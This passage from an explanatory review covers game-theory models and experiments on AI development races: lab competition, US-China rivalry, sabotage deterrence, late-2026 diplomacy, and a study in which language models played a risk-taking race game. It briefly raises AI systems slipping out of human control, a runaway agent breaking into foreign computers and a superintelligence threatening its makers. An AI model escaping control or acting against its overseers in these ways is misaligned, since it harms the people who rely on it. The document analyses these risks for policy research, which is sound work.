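Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50 percent research share is also an assumption, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that share. The finding that most of the incentive to hurry comes from the contest therefore follows largely from the assumed pace, because discounting and the hazard externality are too weak to produce that pace on their own.

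Gan also ran the model with a full-speed risk of 25 percent.

| | Full-speed risk 75% | Full-speed risk 25% |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk under a common rule** | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| **Percentage points of risk added by racing** | 69 | 21 |
| **Research share without the contest** | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| **Contest's part of the gap, average of both orders** | 65% | 44% |

In the 25 percent case, racing still accounts for most of the danger, but the hazard externality now contributes more of it than the contest does. Fining labs for the risks they impose on others would therefore become more important relative to making the prize less exclusive.

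The model can't match a 50 percent research share if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, because discounting and the hazard externality already push labs past that share, however weak the contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates aren't for a takeoff at full speed.

The fit also fails when the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The same danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so hurrying avoids more of it. If the strength of the contest stays at its original value, labs facing a 9-month takeoff put everything except the safety share into capability research, and the risk is 77 percent. Labs still race in this case, but the assumed 50 percent share no longer describes their behavior. The fit fails in a third case, when more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having systems in use,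 because slowing down then prolongs most of the danger.

### Whether more firms make it worse

In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. Risk rises because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and owns a smaller share of what a catastrophe would destroy. These figures assume that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at any given speed. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan tested.

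Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different assumption about resources. In Gan's model, every new lab has its own computing power, while in theirs, firms divide a fixed pool of resources and each splits its share between speed and safety. Dividing the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives.

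They also find a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. With fewer firms, each expects to gain from reaching AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk on one side of the critical number and lowers it on the other. A policy that limits computing power could therefore increase the risk in some markets. Mergers, binding commitments and a cautious publicly run competitor can each help in some settings.

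Both models count against breaking up large AI companies on safety grounds. Armstrong and colleagues' one-winner race is a partial exception, because adding teams sometimes lowered the risk.

### Rushing to release first

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) studies when two firms release a product. More development time makes the product better and safer, but the first firm to release gets the larger market share. Any harm falls on society and doesn't affect the firms' profits.

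In Qi's main example, the first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market. A firm with no competitor would release at time 2.40, in the model's units, when its product has reached 91 percent of the best possible quality. The best date for society is slightly later, at 2.64. With two firms, the first release comes at 0.38, when the product is at 32 percent of the best quality. At that point, 70 percent of the market for a poor product is worth as much as 30 percent of the market for a good product later. Almost all the haste in this example comes from fear of being second, since ignoring the harm only moves the release from 2.64 to 2.40.

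Qi has both firms releasing at 0.38, but that doesn't follow from these numbers. If they released together, each would earn about 0.15, while a firm that let its rival go first and waited until 2.40 would earn about 0.21. It is more plausible that one firm would rush its release and the other would release a better system later. The total harm would then be smaller than Qi calculates, but the first release would be just as premature.

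A minimum quality standard solves the problem in this model because firms can no longer release early. A compulsory waiting period lowers the product's quality if firms have to stop improving it once they submit it for review. With a wait of 0.19, they would submit at 0.19 and release at 0.38 as before, but at 17 percent of the best quality instead of 32 percent. If they could keep working during the review, the wait would improve the product. Voluntary pledges help only if rivals can see a breach and punish it.

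### The suicide region

Qi's firms ignore the harm because it falls on others. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, it falls on them too and still doesn't stop them. Two players are already racing to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π, which here is the chance of a safe outcome. Success is worth V to the winner and nothing to the loser, and failure costs both players D. Their expected payoffs are

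- **first to deploy:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **second:** −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe terms cancel, as noted earlier, so going first is better whenever πV is greater than I.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that deployment costs 1, is 90 percent likely to be safe and is worth 10 if safe, while a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for each player. The first player to deploy expects to lose 2 and the second expects to lose 10, so both want to be first, even though deploying has a negative expected value. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the expected losses are 92 and 100, so going first is still better by 8.

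The paper calls the range of V where this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from about 1.1 to 12.2 when D is 100, and up to 112 when D is 1,000. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it makes deployment not worth the risk in more cases without making anyone less eager to go first.

A player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If the rival's deployment were only 80 percent likely to be safe, the expected loss from being second would be 20 instead of 10 when D is 100, and 200 instead of 100 when D is 1,000. Fear of catastrophe then speeds up the race, even if both players think their own system is safer and at least one of them is therefore wrong.

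The paper proposes requiring the first player to post a deposit, which it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To make the players as careful as their joint interest requires, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, more than anyone could pay. Sharing the prize also works, but when D is 100 the second player would need about 48 percent of it, much more than the windfall clause described earlier would redistribute.

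### When danger slows the race

By contrast, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models the race without a finishing line described earlier, finds that permanent racing is irrational when the danger is high enough. Each firm can see the other's speed, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α (alpha) with its own capability and shrink at a rate β (beta) with its rival's. Safety improves at speed g, and capability can grow at a speed of at most 1.

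If both firms slow to the speed of safety, each gives up some growth but is also spared its rival's growth. The cost to each is (1 − g)(α − β). A leader that slows while its rival keeps going is not spared anything, so its cost is (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two costs are 0.5 and 1. For a constant hazard whenever capability is ahead of safety, there are three cases:

- **Hazard below 0.5:** the firms race, and they can't sustain a slower pace.
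- **Hazard from 0.5 to 1:** racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- **Hazard above 1:** pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless is not, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

Even in the third case, the firms slow down only from some starting points. If capability is already far ahead of safety, safety would take so long to catch up that the leader keeps racing. The leader's existing systems would also stay dangerous during the wait.

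Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a rival can see a firm's new capability only once the firm deploys it, the firm can race in secret until then and build a lead the rival can't undo. In the middle case, pacing survives only if the delay between development and deployment is short enough. With the discount rate used in the paper's examples, raising the hazard from 0.7 to 0.9 roughly triples the delay that pacing can withstand. When the hazard is above the upper limit, pacing can survive any delay. To reveal progress sooner, the paper suggests an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access to a lab.

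*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) changes two of these assumptions. In its model, only developing new systems is dangerous, and a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both eventually stop, and they stop sooner if the hazard is higher.

Rivalry still adds a great deal of risk in this version. In one example, if the market splits evenly whatever the firms do, they stop when the total chance of disaster reaches about 22 percent. If most of the market goes to the more capable firm, they may continue until it reaches about 78 percent. These percentages come from the paper's formulas and illustrative settings.

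Racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, or if each thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops. If firms trust each other too little, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium.

### Why the models disagree

The models differ on what a disaster costs the firms, and on what happens when one of them holds back.

| Model | Cost of a disaster to the firms | If one firm holds back | Effect of greater danger |
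|---|---|---|---|
| **Gan** | All lose their business | Its rivals slow down a little | Labs slow down |
| **Qi** | None | Its rival takes more of the market | No effect on release |
| ***Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*** | The same loss for both | Its rival deploys instead | No effect on the choice to go first |
| ***Cooperating against Catastrophe*** | Both lose all future profits | Its rival can respond by slowing | Can end permanent racing |
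| **Fudenberg and Koh** | Both lose all future profits | Its rival can respond by stopping | Firms stop sooner if they can see each other stop |

The suicide region depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will certainly deploy, with the same chance of catastrophe, so waiting can't prevent anything. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability p, and that both players get zero if neither deploys. In the example where a catastrophe means a loss of 100, waiting is worth −10p and going first is worth −2, so waiting is better if p is below 20 percent. If the loss is 1,000, waiting is better if p is below 92 percent. The size of the catastrophe now matters a great deal, and if it is large enough, even a small chance that the rival will also wait justifies waiting.

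The paper defends its assumption by arguing that the race has already begun. The assumption fits a final sprint in which one deployment decides the outcome and nobody can respond afterwards. It is harder to defend for the years before that, when labs release many systems and can watch what their rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes those years better, but it assumes that falling behind only lowers a firm's profits, so it doesn't account for a state that fears losing its independence if it comes second.

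The models also seem to give conflicting results about openness. In Armstrong and colleagues' one-winner race, teams usually took more risk when they could see each other's capability. But in Gan's model, complete publication removes the race altogether, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, quick detection helps firms slow down. The results differ partly because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so a team can use what it learns to undercut a rival but can't reward the rival for holding back.

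Even when firms can respond, more openness may not help at first. Fudenberg and Koh find that at middling levels of trust, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping early becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still. Qi adds that if the slower firm plans to give its system away, the leader may release sooner to earn what it can before the free competitor arrives.

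## Rivalry between the United States and China

No higher authority can impose a common rule on the United States and China, so each has to look after its own security. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how two states that only want to be safe can still end up in an arms race. In this security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, which makes the other less safe, so the other arms in response. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and neither state can tell the other's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

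Defensive AI capabilities are hard to distinguish from offensive ones. A system that finds software flaws can help a country repair its own networks or break into a rival's. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that two states could therefore go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

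### A model of two countries

Abraham and colleagues at RAND model the rivalry as one choice for each country, between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by taking resources away from reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B, from adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

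Accelerating always raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the rival is careful, accelerating also creates a danger that reduces the country's payoff by c. If the rival is already accelerating, the danger exists anyway, so there is no further reduction.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, which are invented numbers. Accelerating then gains a country 24 before any downsides are subtracted. The table shows one country's expected payoffs.

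| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline, if c is 10** | 60 | 26 |
| **Accelerate, if c is 10** | 74 | 50 |
| **Baseline, if c is 40** | 60 | −4 |
| **Accelerate, if c is 40** | 44 | 20 |

When c is 10, a country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 40, it is an assurance game, and a country does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent (24/40) likely to hold back too. If c were 240, the threshold would be 10 percent.

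Restraint therefore becomes more stable if both countries see more danger in hurrying, if the country that finishes second gets a larger share of the benefits, or if accelerating improves a country's odds less. It also becomes more stable if the danger is greater when both countries hurry than when only one does. For example, if c is 40 and both countries hurrying added another 30 to the loss, accelerating against an accelerating rival would bring −10 instead of 20, and holding back would be better in every case.

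The threat of retaliation can sustain restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma. In a version with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and once one country cheats, both accelerate permanently. Each round is in effect the time a rival needs to notice cheating and respond. Ignoring income from ordinary AI before AGI arrives, the paper's formula implies that when c is 10, the threat deters cheating as long as AGI has less than about a 42 percent chance of arriving in the round when a country cheats. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI approaches, and easier as detection gets faster.

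The model assumes that companies follow their governments and that both governments agree on the danger. It also assumes that AGI arrives equally soon at either pace, so it omits the extra time for safety research, which is a main reason for going slowly.

A second RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds the option of sabotage. It finds that the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but that in a single round each does best by sabotaging the other. In Root's model, new "wonder weapons", the possibility of a pre-emptive strike and repeated play all make the rivalry less stable, although repeated play can help in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Both papers find that cooperation becomes possible when the shared dangers are large enough.

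### Whether winning is worth much

The case for racing assumes that the gap between A and B is enormous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Later that year, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would neglect safety, and that even if they avoided an accident, a Chinese lead would allow China to "militarily dominate democracies". On this view, a country that slows down alone gives its rival a power it may never be able to challenge.

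In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premise that advanced AI would give a country a decisive advantage, and argue that this makes racing to build it self-defeating. A country that expected its rival to gain such an advantage would have reason to attack the rival's data centres or chip factories first, even at the risk of war. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in command of the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

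If those dangers make victory worth little, the countries are in an assurance game. Suppose each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country then does better to hold back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on compliance can support an agreement even if they are far from perfect.

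But a country can fear superintelligence and still build it. In another example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. The United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, so it builds. If it put the chance of China building at 5 percent, it would hold back.

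Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a government could control the AI and what its rival intends. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to bring total dominance. A government that expects a large but limited advantage, and thinks it can control the system, may still find winning worthwhile. The danger to democracy may not deter leaders who expect to hold the new power themselves.

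Others doubt that the advantage would be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, a country could survive coming second, which would weaken both the case for racing and the fear of a pre-emptive war. Bauschard points out that a better AI model is not enough to produce drones, which also need factories, minerals, energy and trained military units. China might also see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act against Taiwan before the lead became permanent.

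Sarah Kreps argues instead, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that faster development could stabilize relations between the powers by bringing clarity. This is plausible if they mainly fear not knowing who is ahead. It is much less reassuring if the uncertainty ends with one country clearly in front, or with a system that nobody controls.

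### When talk of a race helps start one

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that calling AI development a race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. The description encourages people to cut corners, makes cooperation look naive, and can persuade a rival to start racing. Such talk matters more in an assurance game, where each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, than in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would race anyway.

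American politicians speak freely of winning an AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but finds that China so far does not appear determined to race to superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues also cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

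Exercises at RAND suggest that beliefs about a race affect what people recommend. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) asked participants how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. The exercises don't show where those beliefs came from. Talk of a race may also be accurate, and avoiding the word would not slow a rival that had already decided to race.

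### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should deter a race by threatening sabotage. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project, perhaps by secretly interfering with training or physically attacking data centres. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

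In the two-country example, a country that accelerates against a careful rival gains 24 and loses 10. If sabotage could cancel the gain more than about 58 percent of the time, the country would lose more than it gained on average. Deterrence can therefore work without trust, but each country has to believe that the other can carry out its threat of sabotage.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that the threat of sabotage isn't credible, because neither country could do enough damage to the other without nuclear weapons. An attempt might also start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent. In Root's model, mutual sabotage is the bad outcome both countries want to escape.

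Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops, and on keeping future options open, rather than try to win or slow the race. This strategy requires less from China than a treaty would, but it leaves the pace of development unchanged.

### Forty-three simulated races

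Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. In the standard version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects. Teams can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 simulation games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it themselves. Companies usually sided with their own governments, and in quite a few games the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

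Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. Facilitators sometimes asked each party privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a large research programme chose to cheat. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

Good outcomes were most likely when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over years and agreed on strict verification. Military build-ups were sometimes less destabilising than growing cyber power, perhaps because teams could build up cyber power in secret.

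These results can help identify ways an agreement might fail, but not how often real agreements would fail. The evidence comes from three facilitators who helped design the game, ran it and then wrote about it. Facilitators filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The game also starts in race-like conditions and gives teams goals to win, and there was no comparison version without a race. At least 39 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. That makes their refusal to delay more striking, but players face no real consequences from a catastrophe in a game.

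### What governments did in late 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

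A hotline can stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, since a runaway AI agent that breaks into foreign computers may look much like a state's hackers. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the hotline, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries' AI talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release, but China's public summary didn't mention such checks.

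Chinese warnings about loss of control also grew stronger. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay that described early signs of frontier models slipping out of human control and raised the possibility of a threat to human survival. President Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security and keep AI under human control when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). These statements matter because cooperation in the RAND models depends on both countries seeing the danger. However, such statements are easy to make, and they don't commit China to developing AI more slowly.

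On the same day, Trump opposed global AI regulation (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026). A new US chip rule also took effect that day. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described AI chips and export controls as unresolved disputes. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026), analysts said the new curbs would test the improvement in relations.

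The chip rule could improve or reduce safety. If it lengthens the American lead, American labs could take more care, according to the one-winner race model of Armstrong and colleagues. But China may see the rule as an attempt to gain lasting dominance, which would make restraint harder to agree on. And the rule gives American labs more time only if they use their lead to slow down.

On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would seek a wider agreement, a "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The checks could address the trust problem more directly than a hotline does, but the compact is still only a proposal, and Trump's position makes binding global rules unlikely for now.

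### What the two countries could check

Arms control inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which suggests that this is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would meet both because it would need huge data centres that satellites could see.

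Satellites can reveal large construction projects but not what the computers inside are doing. The same chips can train a stronger model or run an existing one for customers. Frontier labs do both, so a superintelligence project may look much like their ordinary business. Katzke and Futerman concede that detection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far less computing power.

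From the outside, each country could check the other's largest data centres and perhaps estimate its total computing power. It could not reliably check whether a particular training run was under way, how capable an unreleased model was, or how carefully a lab had tested it. Those checks would require outside auditors, whistleblowers or monitoring built into the chips. The incident channel announced in September doesn't allow such checks, because each country learns only what the other chooses to report.

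How much verification matters depends on which game the United States and China are in. If the stakes are as high as Katzke and Futerman suppose, modest confidence that the rival is complying may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country must also be able to detect cheating in time to respond.

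## Experiments on races, rank and risk-taking

In game-theory models, players work out which choice benefits them most or copy whoever is doing well. Experiments can test whether people behave that way when they have a rival, money at stake and the option of taking a risk to get ahead.

### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the many-round race described earlier into a game for two people. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Their average age was 28, and 44 percent were South African.

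Each participant played a company racing a competitor to "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points each round, as follows.

| Points for the player | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

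The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, which made its expected length nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a "personal setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent that was fixed for each pair. For example, a winner who had been unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40 percent risk if the maximum was 60 percent. Each player could see the other's past moves, progress and accumulated risk.

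| Maximum risk of a setback | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of moves that were unsafe, from round 2** | 64% | 56% | 56% |

Domingos and Han had announced in advance that they would compare the 60 and 90 percent versions, and they found no difference. They added the 10 percent version later. Participants in that version played unsafely more often, a small to moderate effect of about a third of a standard deviation. However, about seven in ten of them were South African, compared with fewer than a quarter in the 60 percent version. The difference in unsafe play is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for nationality and other personal characteristics.

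People took surprisingly many risks in the 90 percent version, where the winner could often expect fewer points than the loser. Suppose one player is unsafe for nine rounds, while the other is safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards. The first player wins by half a step with 118 points, but has a 90 percent chance of losing them all, and so expects about 12. The loser keeps about 17. In its standard settings, the evolutionary model that accompanies the experiment predicts almost no unsafe play at this level of risk.

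Participants' taste for risk doesn't explain their choices either. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to act unsafely in the race.

In the main analysis, the rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player would choose unsafe. Among players who had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe rather than safe. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, they were 2.7 times as high. If a player had an even chance of choosing unsafe after a safe move by the rival, the chance after an unsafe move would be about 65 percent in the first case and 73 percent in the second.

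Differences between pairs may explain some of this. When Domingos and Han allowed for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout the race, the first figure fell from 1.8 to 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Even so, people who match a rival's unsafe move behave much as the race-to-the-bottom account predicts.

### Whether falling behind mattered

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The next table compares a player one step behind with a player who is level, using the coefficients from the fullest analysis.

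| Moves in the previous round | Odds of choosing unsafe when one step behind, relative to being level |
|---|---|
| **Both safe** | 1.34 |
| **Player safe, rival unsafe** | 1.08 |
| **Player unsafe, rival safe** | 0.84 |
| **Both unsafe** | 0.81 |

Being behind is associated with more unsafe play mainly when both players have just played safe. That result is statistically significant if the analysis includes each player's opening move (p = 0.048), but not if it omits that move (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, being behind is associated with less unsafe play. When the analysis assumes one effect for all four combinations of the two players' last moves, being behind has no clear association with unsafe play.

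Falling behind could still make players take more risks. Unsafe moves are faster, so players who habitually choose them tend to end up in the lead, which could hide this effect. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start could separate the effect of position from that of habit.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment also can't show how much risk people would have taken without one. And a setback destroyed only the unsafe player's own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The game doesn't test whether people would be more careful with other people's lives than with their own £2, or less careful because others would bear most of the harm.

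### Language models in the same race

Companies increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents, so it also matters how AI systems behave in a race. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Most were small, cheap versions, so the results may not apply to the most capable models.

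The table gives the share of unsafe moves for five of the models. The figures for people come from the first experiment and leave out the opening round.

| Maximum risk of a setback | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
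| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models were more cautious than people on average. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 was unsafe 33 percent of the time. Opus was almost always unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Judging by its average, it was probably also mostly safe at 60 percent. This is close to the best joint policy, since both players get a higher payoff at the two higher risk levels if both are safe. But a model may cooperate more readily with a copy of itself than with a competitor's model.

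GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but its choices followed a very different pattern. Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each group to predict the next move from five facts: the player's last move, the rival's last move, the gap between them, the risk level and the round. The rival's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The gap mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the risk level mattered most for two of the Gemini models. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most like people in this respect, with 51 percent of the weight on the rival's last move.

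People also varied much more than GPT-5-nano. An algorithm found eleven common patterns in the first five rounds of the races. All eleven appeared among people, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races followed one of just three.

Because a language model can choose a move without understanding the game, Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. When the researchers presented the same game through different stories, its share of unsafe moves ranged from zero to about a third. They did not give the seven main models this test, so those models' choices may reflect the wording of the game as much as its incentives.

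The prompts described the company's executive in terms ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured taste for risk had almost no relationship with unsafe play. If a company let an AI agent decide how much testing to do, the agent's instructions could therefore matter more than the state of the race.

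### Races with three to five models

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two small OpenAI models.

| Share of unsafe moves | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players grew, although in theory extra competitors make unsafe play more tempting. The test is weak because each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races, and adding players also changed the points on offer and lengthened the prompt.

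Trailing mattered for one of the two models. With no description of the executive, 20 percent of GPT-5-nano's moves were unsafe when it was leading or tied for the lead, compared with 33 percent when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84 and 87 percent.

When the prompt described an executive who was fond of risk, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed. It was unsafe 63 percent of the time in the lead and 50 percent of the time in last place. This is probably because players who are often unsafe move faster, so they are more likely to be in the lead. The same effect complicates the results for people.

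### Why trailing contestants gamble

Economists have a standard explanation for why someone who is losing might take more risks. In 1981 Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen published a theory of tournaments, in which people earn a prize for their rank and not for the amount they produce. In their basic model, two workers each produce an output that depends on effort and luck. The one who produces more gets W₁ and the other gets W₂. A worker keeps adding effort until

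cost of a little more effort = (W₁ − W₂) × resulting increase in the chance of winning.

Contestants put in more effort when the gap between the prizes is larger, and less when luck matters more, because effort then has less influence on who wins.

Lazear and Rosen's workers couldn't choose how much risk to take. Later economists gave contestants that choice, which affects leaders and laggards differently. Suppose one round remains, the leader is 10 points ahead, and the winner gets a prize of 100. Each player can play safe and keep its current score, or take a bet with a 25 percent chance of gaining 20 points, a 25 percent chance of losing 20, and a 50 percent chance of no change. The bet is fair because it neither gains nor loses points on average.

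| Laggard's chance of winning | Leader plays safe | Leader bets |
|---|---|---|
| **Laggard plays safe** | 0% | 25% |
| **Laggard bets** | 25% | 31% |

The laggard does better by betting and the leader by playing safe, regardless of what the other does. Betting raises the laggard's expected prize from zero to 25, even though it adds nothing to its expected score. The laggard can't finish lower than second, so losing points doesn't reduce its prize.

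For the same reason, the laggard would take a bet that loses points on average. If the bad outcome took away 60 points instead of 20, the average loss would be 10 points, but the laggard would still have a 25 percent chance of winning. If the bad outcome is an accident that also costs the laggard money, the bet is still worth taking unless the accident costs more than the prize. The laggard doesn't count harm to outsiders, which makes that harm a hazard externality.

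The incentive is weaker when second place is worth nearly as much as first, which is another argument for sharing the winnings. It is also weaker early in a contest, when a competitor who is behind can still catch up by working harder.

The race experiment fits this theory only partly. An unsafe move always takes a player half a step further than a safe one, so a leader also has a reason to choose it, to stay in front. And because only winners can suffer a setback, a player who takes risks and still loses faces no penalty for them. Players who are behind therefore have less to lose by taking risks than a real company would, since a company could lose its customers over a failed product whether or not it was in the lead.

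### When rank pays nothing

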